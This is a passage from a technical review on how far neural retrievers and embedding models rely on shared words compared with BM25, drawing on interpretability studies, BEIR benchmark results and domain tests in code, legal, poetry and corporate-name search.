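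A much larger test from October 2026 seems to favour word counting. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit each document to contradict one of its original claims, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. One edit changed the claim that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to "often remains elevated". When an edit changed less than 2% of a document, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two dense retrievers did so in 58% and 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

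The researchers conclude that BM25 distinguishes the two versions better, but it can't do so by understanding the negation. BM25 lowers a document's score when an edit removes a query word, or when it adds words that aren't in the query and makes the document longer. The queries also described general topics and didn't specify which version of a claim was wanted. For a query about white blood cell counts after an infection, both versions are relevant, so a retriever may be right to give them nearly equal scores.

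## What the models' internal representations show

Tests of matching and ranking show which texts a model confuses, but not what inside the model causes the error. To find the cause, researchers examine the vectors the model computes, or change part of the model or its input and see whether the score changes.

### Four methods

Vocabulary projection turns a text's vector back into words. During pretraining, BERT learned to guess hidden words with an output component that takes a vector and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. For vocabulary projection, researchers feed this component the vector of a whole text, e. The probability of token i is then

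exp(v_i · g(e)) / Σ_j exp(v_j · g(e)),

where v_i is the token's own vector and g is a function that BERT learned in pretraining. The most probable tokens give a rough, readable description of the text's vector.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's vectors while the model stays fixed. If a probe can predict which word was at each position, the vectors encode the words' identities in an easily readable form.

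If scrambling the words in a model's input does not change its results, those results do not depend on word order.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two nearly identical inputs, such as a passage with and without one extra query word, and copy the output of a single component from the first run into the second. If the second run's score shifts towards that of the first, the component carries information about the extra word. Path patching also holds other components fixed, which shows how the information passes from one component to another.

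### Shared words in a dense retriever's vectors

*What Are You Token About?* (Ram, Bezalel and colleagues, 2022) applied vocabulary projection to DPR, a BERT-based dense retriever that finds Wikipedia passages to answer questions. DPR's contrastive training never used BERT's word-guessing component, but the question "where do the great lakes meet the ocean" still produced relevant words, with "lakes", "ocean", "confluence" and "river" among its top 20 tokens.

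The researchers then looked at the words, excluding stop words, that a question shared with its correct passage. Before retrieval training, 16% of these words were among the top 20 tokens for the question and 8% were among the top 20 for the passage. After training, the figures rose to 63% and 53%. For 71% of questions, the most probable token occurred in both texts.

Passages contain many words that no question mentions, and DPR ranked these much lower than the words a passage shared with its question. The mean reciprocal rank of a passage's words in its own projection was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for the shared words. DPR encodes the passage without the question, so training must have taught it which words people are likely to ask about.

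These results don't show that DPR compares words literally, because a vector that represented only the topic of the Great Lakes would probably also give "lakes" a high probability. The projections also contained useful words that weren't in the question. For "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme Court?", they included "justices" and the answer, "nine".

Important words sometimes ranked low in DPR's vectors, a problem Ram and colleagues call token amnesia. For "Where was Michael Jack born?", "michael" ranked low in the correct passage's vector, and DPR failed to find the passage. Among questions that BM25 answered well, DPR tended to fail when at least one word shared by the question and the passage ranked low in its vectors.

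To compensate, the researchers added word information to each text's vector, giving rare words more weight. DPR had relied too little on word matching for a set of simple questions about people, places and other entities, and the share of these questions with an answer in the top 20 passages rose from 49.7% to 65.4%. On Natural Questions, which resembles DPR's training data, the share rose only from 78.1% to 79.4%.

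### Paraphrases against overlapping distractors

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested vectors from every layer of several models. Each test item was a triplet of an anchor text a, a paraphrase p and a distractor d that shares much of the anchor's wording. A triplet counts as a success if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

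success rate = (1/N) Σ 1[D(a, p) < min(D(a, d), D(p, d))].

N is the number of triplets, the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and D is the distance between two vectors scaled to length 1. D² equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so comparing distances gives the same result as comparing cosines. If each of the three distances were equally likely to be the smallest, the success rate would be 33%.

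The triplets came from two datasets. CounterFact contains unfinished statements of fact, and its distractors name a different person or thing. SugarCrepe++ contains image captions, and its distractors change an object, an attribute or a relation. Rizwan and colleagues used only the captions. The last two columns of the table give each text's Jaccard overlap with the anchor.

| Change | Anchor | How the paraphrase differs | How the distractor differs | Overlap, paraphrase | Overlap, distractor |
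|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Justin Fleming was originally from | "Native to" replaces "originally from" | Another man's name replaces Justin Fleming's, and "is" replaces "was" | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Attribute | People standing near a table with open pizza boxes | The people become "individuals" who are "positioned close to" the table | The boxes are closed | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Relation | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building | The sentence starts with the building, which "contains" the motorcycle | "Outside" replaces "inside" | 0.33 | 0.75 |
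| Swapped objects | A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake | The looking comes first, and "while holding" replaces "holds" | The spoon and the cupcake change places | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, separated the CounterFact triplets almost perfectly. But the paraphrase keeps the name and the distractor replaces it, so even a method that only counts words can find this easy, as the first row shows. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a model does not rely on word overlap.

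The captions were harder for the embedding models, which did best when the distractor changed the main object and much worse when it changed only an attribute or a relation. The models tested on DuQM's search questions had a similar weakness. They detected most replaced nouns but often missed swaps.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested the general-purpose models Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 before and after instruction tuning. Tuning made little difference in the first half of the layers but raised the success rate in later ones. With or without tuning, the models often failed on the captions even in the last layers. The researchers conclude that the influence of shared words comes largely from pretraining.

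It's uncertain how far the caption results apply to search. A caption describes a scene in common, concrete words, while a query is often a question or contains a rare name that narrows the search. Near-copies of the right answer, like those in the caption tests and MathNet-Retrieve's decoys, are also rarer in real collections than in the tests. Someone searching for pictures of people around pizza boxes may not care whether the boxes are open. The results apply more directly to duplicate detection and to product search, where a customer may want a white shirt with blue buttons and not a blue shirt with white ones.

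### The dip around the middle layers

Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to recover the input token at every position, to see whether the failures varied with the strength of word information. The probes were very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

They also tested each layer's vectors on standard embedding tasks. Performance on classification, retrieval and semantic similarity improved at first, stagnated or fell around the middle layers, and rose again in the later ones. Re-ranking performance stayed nearly constant across layers, and clustering generally improved with depth. Word and meaning signals were therefore both weak in roughly the same layers, so the network doesn't simply replace one with the other as it processes text.

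Failures on the triplets were also most common in the layers where individual words were hardest to read. If clearly readable words caused the failures, we would expect the opposite. The way the success rate is defined may partly explain this, because it attributes every failure to shared words, even when the vector represents the text poorly in every respect. Adding distractors with little word overlap would help separate the two causes. The dip probably matters little for search, since embedding models normally take their vectors from the last layer, and the last few layers usually gave the best results.

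Two further experiments tested for practical consequences. In 64% of cases, BERTScore, which rates summaries by comparing token vectors, scored a real summary no higher than a text that reused the wording without summarising. BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities, did so in 20% of cases.

In the other experiment, the researchers edited a model's weights to change one fact and then gave it prompts about other facts. The edit changed the model's most likely next token for 57% of prompts worded like the edited fact and 49% of prompts worded differently, so side effects were common even without similar wording.

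### Information that a ranking may not use

A probe can find word information that has no effect on the ranking. Suppose a query has the vector (1, 0), and two documents have the vectors (0.8, 1) and (0.7, −1), where the second number encodes whether the document contains "240". A probe could recover this information perfectly. But the query's second number is 0, so the dot products are 0.8 and 0.7 regardless of the documents' second numbers.

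Trained networks retain information their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), networks were trained on artificial data in which one property of the input was random noise, unrelated to the task, yet probes still recovered that property well above chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting models, treats a successful probe as evidence that information is present, but not that the model depends on it. Researchers must also choose what to probe for, and according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), probes are mainly useful when researchers already have an idea of which properties might matter.

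Vocabulary projection also doesn't show how much a retriever relies on the word information in its vectors. DPR ranks passages by the dot product of two vectors without computing the word lists, so a shared word at the top of both lists may contribute less to the score than its position suggests. Ram and colleagues changed the rankings by adding word information, but this doesn't measure how much the original rankings relied on the information already there.

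### Scrambled word order

Two studies of word order seem to disagree. Rau and Kamps (2022), in *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?*, found that a BERT re-ranker could do nearly as well without word order as with it. Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, found that shuffling the words in questions substantially reduced DPR's accuracy.

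Rau and Kamps shuffled both queries and passages from MS MARCO and measured nDCG@10. Chen and colleagues shuffled only the questions from Natural Questions and measured the share with an answer in the top 20 passages. The two studies' scores are therefore not comparable.

| System | Training text | Score on normal text | Score on shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT re-ranker | Normal | 69.0 | 51.8 |
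| BERT re-ranker | Shuffled | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| BERT re-ranker without position information | Order invisible to the model | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| DPR | Normal | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Dense retriever trained to imitate BM25 | Normal | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| BM25 (Chen and colleagues) | None | 62.3 | 62.3 |

Most of the disagreement disappears when we compare only models trained on normal text. Shuffling the text reduced the re-ranker's score by 25% and DPR's by 10%. The re-ranker did well on shuffled text only if it was also trained on shuffled text or had no information about positions.

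Shuffling only the test text shows whether a trained model is sensitive to word order. A drop in score may come from missing grammatical information, but also from the shuffled text being unlike anything in training. Training a model without word order shows how much the task requires it. BM25 scored 48.0 on the MS MARCO test, so most of BERT's advantage there can't come from word order. This fits Robertson and Zaragoza's suspicion that word order matters little for judging relevance.

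Architecture doesn't explain DPR's loss either. Chen and colleagues trained a dense retriever with the same architecture on normal sentences, using BM25's top results as the right answers, and it learned to ignore word order almost completely. They did not retrain DPR on shuffled questions, which would show how much of its accuracy depends on word order.

Training on a task that rarely requires word order can also make a model less sensitive to it. Rau and Kamps compared BERT's vectors for normal text with its vectors for the same text after sorting the tokens into a fixed order. The similarity between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.44 before re-ranking training to 0.54 afterwards, even though the training text was in normal order.

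In the same study, BERT's F1 score on Quora's question pairs was 87.0% with normal text and 85.8% when the tokens in each training and test question were sorted. On MNLI, accuracy fell further, from 84.2% to 79.6%. A model can have a good average score and still fail completely on particular pairs. A re-ranker without position information must give "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" the same score for every query because they contain the same words, and it would fail on many PAWS pairs for the same reason.

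### Following a repeated word through a dense retriever

Activation patching can locate the components that respond to word matches. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, van Marken and Petcu (2025) repeated an earlier patching experiment on TAS-B, a dense retriever with six layers of 12 attention heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that determines which other tokens each token takes information from.

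The researchers ran TAS-B on two copies of a passage, one with a query word added to the end and the other with the filler word "a". They then copied internal values from the query-word run into the filler-word run. Copying the values from three of the 72 attention heads, all in the first three layers, restored much of the score difference in highly ranked passages but had little effect in low-ranked ones. Later layers gathered the information into the vector that TAS-B uses to represent the whole passage.

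When the extra word came at the beginning of the passage, patching the same heads lowered the score, so they aren't simple word counters. The experiment used the 100 queries whose scores changed most when the word was added, so it shows where a strong matching signal travels, but not how strong the signal is in an average search.

### A cross-encoder that resembles BM25

In *Pathway to Relevance*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) traced a larger part of the computation in a cross-encoder, a 12-layer MiniLM trained on MS MARCO. They argue that the model computes a semantic variant of BM25, in which words with similar meanings count as partial matches.

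| Component | Location | Apparent function | Counterpart in BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching heads | 13 heads in the first nine layers | Find document words that are the same as a query word or similar to it | Term frequency |
| Word-importance values | The matrix of token vectors | Give each token one number related to its rarity | IDF |
| Query contextualisation heads | One head in each of the next-to-middle layers 8 and 9, counting from 0 | Spread the matches of rare query words to the other query words | None |
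| Relevance scoring heads | Four heads in layer 10 | Combine matches with word importance | Sum over the query words |

The researchers found the heads by path patching, working backwards from the score. They compared each passage with a copy that had one word added at the end, either a query word or a similar one. The effects of patching individual heads had a correlation of 0.99 between the two cases, but were larger for exact matches. The model apparently uses the same components for both kinds of match and gives exact ones more weight.

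They then disabled the 13 matching heads by replacing their outputs with averages. The average score fell from 5.1 to −4.4 for passages with an extra query word, and from −2.0 to −4.6 for passages with an extra similar word. Disabling so many heads could also damage the model in other ways, so the patching results are more specific evidence.

To look for IDF, Lu and colleagues split the matrix of token vectors into components of decreasing size. The largest component assigns each token one number, and these numbers correlated at −0.71 with the tokens' IDF in MS MARCO. To test whether the model uses them, they edited the number for one query word and scored a document containing only that word. The score generally rose when the edit raised the word's importance and fell when it lowered it.

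A second test used more natural passages. The researchers collected 17,537 cases in which inserting an offensive word had raised a passage's score. Reducing the stored importance of those words put the altered passage below the clean one in 80% of cases, while overall ranking quality fell by only 1.4%. This is better evidence than a probe could give that the ranking depends on the stored value, because changing the value changed the ranking.

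Finally, they tried to reproduce the cross-encoder's scores with a simple formula:

score ≈ Σ (a × w + b × m + c × w × m).

The sum runs over the query's tokens. Here w is a token's importance value, m is the total attention from that token to the document in the matching heads, and a, b and c are fitted coefficients. The last product corresponds to IDF times term frequency. The formula's scores correlated at 0.82 with the cross-encoder's, compared with 0.42 for BM25. An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), ran the same test on 12 other collections and found median correlations of 0.84 for the formula and 0.46 for BM25.

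A correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in scores unexplained. The formula also has an advantage over BM25, because m comes from the cross-encoder and may already reflect context. The formula's average nDCG@10 on the 12 collections was 0.45, compared with 0.51 for the cross-encoder and 0.53 for BM25, so it evidently omits something that matters for ranking.

The evidence is also stronger for some parts of BM25 than for others. Attention to a repeated word levelled off, as saturation would predict. For document length, the earlier version of the paper reports that attention rose as the researchers added irrelevant sentences, while the final version reports that it fell. Lu and colleagues examined only one model and did not examine the layers between the attention layers, which might compute something quite different.

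If the account is broadly right, it helps explain why Rau and Kamps's re-ranker could work without word order, since matching words by meaning doesn't require it. It also suggests another source of false matches. One of the "similar" words in the patching experiment was "Toronto", added to a passage about Quebec. Partial matches like this help a model connect "fast" with "speed", but they can also raise the score of a passage about the wrong city because that city is also in Canada.

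## Tests on unfamiliar collections and observations of working systems

A neural retriever learns from its training data which words matter, whereas BM25 recalculates how rare each word is in every collection it searches. The difference matters when a retriever searches texts unlike those it was trained on, which is common because many organisations have no labelled searches of their own to train on.

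### BEIR

*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested ten retrieval systems on 18 English datasets, including tweets, news, financial questions and biomedical papers. Most of the neural systems had been trained on MS MARCO, so nearly all of these texts were new to them. The table shows BM25 and five of the neural systems.

| System | nDCG@10 on MS MARCO | Average difference from BM25 on the 18 datasets | Datasets where it beat BM25 |
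|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | – | – |
| DPR | 0.177 | −47.7% | 1 |
| ANCE | 0.388 | −7.4% | 4 |
| TAS-B | 0.408 | −2.8% | 8 |
| ColBERT | 0.425 | +2.5% | 9 |
| Cross-encoder, re-ranking BM25's top 100 | 0.413 | +11% | 16 |

The dense retriever TAS-B scored 79% higher than BM25 on MS MARCO but lower on ten of the 18 other datasets. DPR was trained on different data, including Natural Questions, the only dataset where it beat BM25. Cross-encoders and ColBERT, which compare individual tokens of the query and document, generalized better to new collections than retrievers that compress each text into one vector.

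BM25 lost on Quora's duplicate questions, scoring 0.789 compared with 0.835 for TAS-B and 0.852 for ANCE. Its wins elsewhere also had causes other than word matching. On a collection of arguments, BM25 scored 0.367 and TAS-B scored 0.162, but TAS-B mostly retrieved very short texts, with a median length of 14 words. Thakur and colleagues trace this preference to the loss function used in training.

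### Relevance labels that favour word matching

Nobody can judge every document in a large collection for every query, so annotators usually judge only documents that existing search systems have found, and all others count as irrelevant. If those systems match words, a new retriever gets no credit for finding a good answer in different words. Term matching produced the candidates for BEIR's biomedical dataset, BioASQ, and seven of the eight methods used for BEIR's tweet dataset also relied on it.

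Thakur and colleagues measured the effect on TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus papers. They judged 980 previously unjudged query-document pairs without knowing which system had retrieved each document, then recalculated the scores.

| System | Top-ten results without a label | nDCG@10, original labels | nDCG@10, completed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| ANCE | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
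| TAS-B | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| ColBERT | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
| Cross-encoder | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |

After the missing labels were added, ANCE moved from just below BM25 to 6.7 points above it. TAS-B gained almost as much but stayed 11 points behind BM25, so missing labels explain only about a third of its original deficit. The cross-encoder's score hardly changed, because it re-ranks BM25's results and annotators had already judged nearly all of those. TREC-COVID's original labels covered results from many different systems, so the bias may be worse in collections whose creators used only word matching to find candidates.

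The systems tested in BEIR are now several generations old. Newer embedding models often beat BM25 on collections they were not trained on, as several did on SABER-Math, although a top rank on a general benchmark did not guarantee a high score there. But in comparisons from 2025 and 2026, BM25 still beat a small dense retriever on company documents, came close to dense retrieval in code search, and led or trailed on Arabic poetry depending on how people worded their queries.

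### Too little weight on shared words

Neural retrievers may have done poorly on new collections because they gave too little weight to important query words. Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021) tested this in *Match Your Words!* with the weight log [p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)] from the theory behind BM25, where p is the share of relevant documents that contain a word and q is the share of other documents that contain it. They calculated it twice for each query word. The first weight uses the documents that people labelled relevant, and measures how useful the word is. The second treats the retriever's top 100 results as the relevant documents, and measures how strongly the retriever favours the word. The second minus the first is negative if the retriever returns too few documents with the word, and positive if it returns too many.

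Suppose 80% of the relevant documents contain a rare name, but only 40% of a retriever's top 100 do, and the name occurs in 0.01% of other documents. The name's weight is 10.6 based on the relevant documents and 8.8 based on the retriever's results, a difference of −1.8. One of the real queries was whether the bacterium *Legionella pneumophila* causes pneumonia. The word "legionella" had a weight of 14.85 according to the labels, 15.08 for BM25, and only 10.63 for a simple dense retriever.

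All the neural models in the study were trained on MS MARCO. On test queries for the same collection, the average difference was −0.26 for the simple dense retriever and −0.07 for TAS-B. On two BEIR collections, one about the coronavirus and one about finance, it widened to −0.38 for the simple dense retriever and −0.17 for TAS-B. The models particularly underestimated words that were much more common in the new collection than in MS MARCO, which suggests that they had learned how important words were in MS MARCO specifically. BM25 erred in the other direction, with an average of +0.83 on the new collections. It returned too many documents containing the query's words, as expected of a method that uses no other evidence.

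Formal and colleagues also looked at important words that occurred in fewer than ten of the more than 500,000 training queries. Every neural model gave these words less weight, relative to their usefulness, than it gave to important words that appeared more often in training. The simple dense retriever's nDCG@10 was 0.27 lower on queries with unfamiliar words than on queries with familiar ones, and ColBERT's was 0.38 lower. TAS-B's barely changed, and BM25's was 0.10 higher. The comparison covers only 37 queries with unfamiliar words and 55 with familiar ones, and the unfamiliar words were also rarer in the collection, which helps BM25.

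In an extreme version of this failure, the top result contains no words from the query. A dense retriever can return such a passage, but BM25 can't, because it scores the passage zero. Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Are We There Yet?*, counted how often this happened on about 49,000 MS MARCO queries and had people judge the results.

| Model | Queries whose top passage shared no token with them | Relevant passages among those judged |
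|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a smaller BERT, without retrieval training | 46.5% | 0% |
| The same model with ordinary retrieval training | 0.33% (163 queries) | 31% |
| TAS-B | 0.08% (37 queries) | 62% |

The paper prints 0.01% for TAS-B, apparently by mistake. Without retrieval training, the model's vectors were useless for search. Training on relevance labels taught it to match words, as Ram and colleagues also found with DPR. For TAS-B, the top passage shared no token with the query in only 37 of 49,000 queries. About 23 of those passages were relevant, and BM25 could not have retrieved them. The other 14 or so were irrelevant.

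TAS-B also beat BM25 on queries with very rare words, including some that were almost absent from training. This agrees with Formal and colleagues' result for TAS-B and suggests that careful training can largely prevent the problem on a familiar collection. Unfamiliar topics also did little harm on that collection. When Hofstätter and colleagues grouped the training queries by topic and left out a tenth of the topics, the model's mean reciprocal rank on test queries about those topics was 0.334, compared with 0.338 after training on all the topics and 0.190 for BM25. BEIR also changes the kind of text and the task, which is evidently harder.

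Together, the two studies show that a retriever can also fail by giving shared words too little weight. Simply making retrievers less sensitive to overlap could therefore make them worse at finding a rare name.

### Can a test on new data reveal a shortcut?

Developers often take a good score on an unfamiliar dataset as evidence that a model has learned the intended rule. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They took ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset, which answer questions by selecting words from a passage, and ranked them in two ways.

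One ranking used accuracy on five other datasets. The other used reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to the question's words in the passage, or one that contains some of those words. To measure reliance, the researchers split SQuAD's own test questions into those a shortcut could solve and those it could not, then measured how much lower accuracy was on the second group. The drop was between 4% and 12% for the shortcut based on distance from the question's words, and below 2% for the one based on shared words within the answer.

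The table shows the Kendall correlation between each accuracy ranking and the ranking by average reliance. A value of 1 means that the models with the highest accuracy also relied least on shortcuts. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained a RoBERTa model on each dataset and measured its average fall in accuracy on SQuAD.

| Dataset | Correlation with robustness to shortcuts | Fall in accuracy after training on this dataset |
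|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD, the ordinary test | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

With only ten models, the differences among the top four are too small to mean much. But accuracy on Natural Questions or SearchQA is a weak indicator of whether a model relies on shortcuts, and the ordinary SQuAD test was a better one. Someone who picked a model by its score on Natural Questions or NewsQA could end up with one that depends 23% more on shortcuts than the most robust model.

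One reason may be that the datasets share shortcuts. The last column shows that models trained on the other datasets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, so the same incidental correlations must exist in several collections. A shortcut can therefore raise a model's score on new data instead of lowering it. This can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was the best dataset for exposing shortcuts and one of the worst for training.

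Štefánik and colleagues studied only one task and only shortcuts that earlier researchers had identified, but their result still shows that a good score on new data doesn't prove understanding. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary test scores, which barely predicted how models would do on HANS. A question-matching dataset from a different website may contain the same correlation between shared words and shared meaning.

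### Company documents

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large lead for BM25 over dense retrieval. The researchers tested the retrievers with 500 questions about a fictional company's records, including wiki pages, emails and chat messages. Each retriever found five extracts per question and passed them to the same language model, which wrote the answer. The score, out of 100, combines the answer's correctness and completeness.

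The smallest collection had 1,144 documents, including 326 traps and all the documents needed for the answers. A trap is a document about the right subject that gives the wrong version, date or decision. The researchers then added other documents in stages until there were 511,959.

| Documents | BM25 | Dense retrieval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 16.6 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 44.2 | 20.7 |
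| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 19.2 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 20.6 |

BM25 already had most of its lead on the smallest collection, so collection size alone doesn't explain it. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to questions that contain precise names and terms, and to traps that are similar in meaning to the right documents but wrong on the facts. When they paraphrased a sample of about 150 questions, BM25 still led by 12 points on the smallest collection. A paraphrase can keep a project name or a version number, so exact word matches may still explain the lead.

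The dense retriever had only 0.6 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that BM25 would beat the best embedding models. Real employees might also remember less of a document's wording than these questions contain.

### Code search

Programmers search code for the file they need to change, and code is full of rare names that identify a file almost uniquely. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,265 descriptions of changes to ten Python projects and tested whether retrievers could find the files the programmers had edited. Grep is a standard tool for finding exact strings.

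Much of the apparent advantage of dense retrieval came from how the researchers set up the comparison. They had both methods search short pieces of files, which suits embedding models, but BM25 works better on whole files. On the benchmark's edited issue reports, the main embedding model led BM25 by 0.121 in nDCG@10 when both searched short pieces, but by only 0.034 when BM25 searched whole files. Counting edited test files as correct raised the lead to 0.165, because the embedding model tended to rank test files highly. On programmers' own descriptions of their changes, its lead over whole-file BM25 was between 0.059 and 0.125. These comparisons slightly favour BM25, since the researchers chose its setting using the same queries.

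To see when exact words help, Xue and colleagues found the rarest word that each query shared with the correct file. Dense retrieval scored 0.125 higher than whole-file BM25 on the quarter of queries where this word was most common, but BM25 scored 0.046 higher on the quarter where it was rarest. This is consistent with the IDF formula, but the trend is weak for individual queries, with a correlation of −0.12 in the version that searched short pieces. A preplanned test on 29 other projects found a trend in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

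The embedding model also depended on these words. Replacing the five rarest shared words with invented strings lowered its score by between a third and almost a half. Many of the replaced words were ordinary, though, so the edits may also have removed part of the query's meaning.

One change to the data-analysis library pandas shows how a shared word can mislead a search. The programmer's title for the change began with "DOC" and mentioned "docs" because the code did not behave as documented. BM25 ranked a file of documentation settings first and the correct file eighth, while the embedding model ranked the correct file first. After a language model rewrote the description in terms used in the code, BM25 ranked the correct file first and the embedding model ranked it seventh.

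BM25 did strictly better than dense retrieval on more than a fifth of the queries. Neither trained classifiers nor language models could predict which ones from the query.

### Legal citations

Judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union often repeat the wording of earlier judgments they cite. In *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025), Mori, Yih and colleagues used a citing paragraph as the query and the paragraphs it cites as the correct results.

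| System | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's Ada-v2 embeddings | 37.3% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| SBERT, a small dense model, without legal training | 31.4% | 52.1% | 64.9% |
| SBERT, fine-tuned on the court's citations | 41.8% | 67.3% | 79.4% |
| LegalBERT, fine-tuned on the court's citations | 42.0% | 68.6% | 81.8% |

BM25 beat every model without legal training on four of the study's seven measures, and Ada-v2 led on the other three. But a model fine-tuned on only the earliest 10% of the data had a Recall@5 of 64.2%, slightly above BM25's.

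The citing and cited paragraphs shared less wording, on average, when only BM25 found the cited paragraph in its top five than when both BM25 and Ada-v2 did. They had an average of 42 three-word runs in common in the first case and 56 in the second. Mori and colleagues suggest that other material in a long query can obscure the quoted part in its embedding. In one case the query dealt with two topics and the citation concerned the second, but four of Ada-v2's top five results were about the first.

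The comparison doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that BM25 handles the less literal citations better, because it leaves out the citations that only Ada-v2 found, which might share even fewer words. Less overlap could simply make a citation harder for both systems to find. The labels also favour word matching, since judges often copy from the paragraphs they cite. Lawyers rarely search with text from an existing judgment, so BM25 would probably be less useful to them than it was in this test.

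### Half-remembered poems

Comparing collections can't show whether BM25 succeeded because of wording or something else. Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *What the Query Remembers*, therefore edited the wording of the same queries. They tested BM25 and nine embedding models on classical Arabic poetry, with one correct poem per query. For one collection, they wrote 244 queries imitating someone who half-remembers a poem, and about a third of these quoted at least three consecutive words. For the other, they wrote 258 abstract descriptions that seldom quoted anything.

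| Queries | BM25, Recall@5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-remembered, all | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Half-remembered, with a quotation | 100% | 86.3% |
| Half-remembered, without a quotation | 62.2% | 64.6% |
| Abstract | 39.2% | 74.8% |

Adding half a verse from the correct poem to queries that had no quotation raised BM25's recall by 37.8 points, to 100%. It raised the Qwen embedding model's recall by 12.8 to 23.2 points, depending on the verse. Rewriting the quoted words in 79 other queries lowered BM25's recall from 100% to 64.6% and Qwen's from 86.1% to 67.1%. The poems and the information people wanted stayed the same, so the wording must have caused most of the change. Qwen also benefited from shared words, but less than BM25 did.

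BM25 did well at finding a particular poem but not at finding poems on a theme. For 200 queries that named only a topic, such as grey hair and its effect on the mind, a language model judged BM25's results the worst among the ten systems. Two people judged a sample without knowing which system had produced each result, and they also placed BM25 below the only embedding model in their comparison.

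More capable models may depend less on overlap. Zouak and colleagues replaced the verses in the search index with prose explanations, which changed how many words each poem shared with a query. They correlated that change with the change in retrieval success. On the collection with abstract queries, the correlation was 0.61 for BM25, 0.37 for the embedding model LaBSE and 0.17 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the most accurate system. Across the nine embedding models, the rank correlation between this dependence on overlap and Recall@5 works out at −0.73.

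Nine models are too few to establish such a pattern, and it did not reappear in the other collection. Dependence can be measured there by how far recall falls when the query contains no quotation. The size of this drop had almost no correlation with a model's overall recall. The two measures are not equivalent, and recall cannot fall far for a model that rarely finds the right poem.

### Company names

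Banks and large buyers need to know which of their customers or suppliers belong to the same corporate group. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, built a test of this from US government contract records, in which suppliers report their parent companies. The test has 13,716 true pairs of subsidiary and parent, and three false pairs for each true one.

The test used three kinds of false pairs: a subsidiary with the parent of a random other group, pairs that shared a distinctive word, and pairs that had passed the kind of rough filter real systems use to select candidates. With random pairs, all five matching methods had a false-match rate of 0.0%. With pairs that shared a distinctive word, the rate was 4.6% for a TF-IDF method based on runs of three characters and 6.5% for a small embedding model. With filtered pairs, the highest rate was 3.2%. A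 test with only random pairs would have missed nearly all the false matches, even though a working system mostly has to decide about pairs that already look alike.

A lack of overlap was also a poor guide, because the names in 23.5% of the true pairs had no distinctive word in common, as with the aerospace company Heico and its subsidiary Blue Aerospace. No method found more than 4.7% of these pairs. The names alone don't show that one company owns the other, so these misses aren't failures to understand language. A system would have to look up the answer in ownership records.

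Gupta also found a shortcut in an earlier version of the test, where each false pair consisted of two subsidiaries. Parent companies often had no address in the records, so a trained model could separate true from false pairs by checking whether both companies had an address. The model reached an F1 score of 88% on the pairs without a shared word while learning nothing about ownership.

### BM25 as a check on a benchmark

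The share of queries for which BM25 ranks a correct text first is a quick measure of how far a benchmark rewards word matching. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) used it to check two sets of questions. A language model wrote the first set from passages in 200 Wikipedia articles. The researchers rejected any question that shared four consecutive words with its passage or scored above 0.35 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. The language model then paraphrased the remaining questions, and the paraphrases had to pass the same filter.

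BM25 still ranked the correct passage first for 36.3% of the final 951 questions. Even after long shared phrases were removed, many questions evidently still had one or two rare words that were enough to identify the passage. For the second set, 4,303 questions that real readers had asked about research papers, the figure was 22.7%. Kuehlkamp and colleagues take both figures as evidence that their benchmark does not mainly test word matching.

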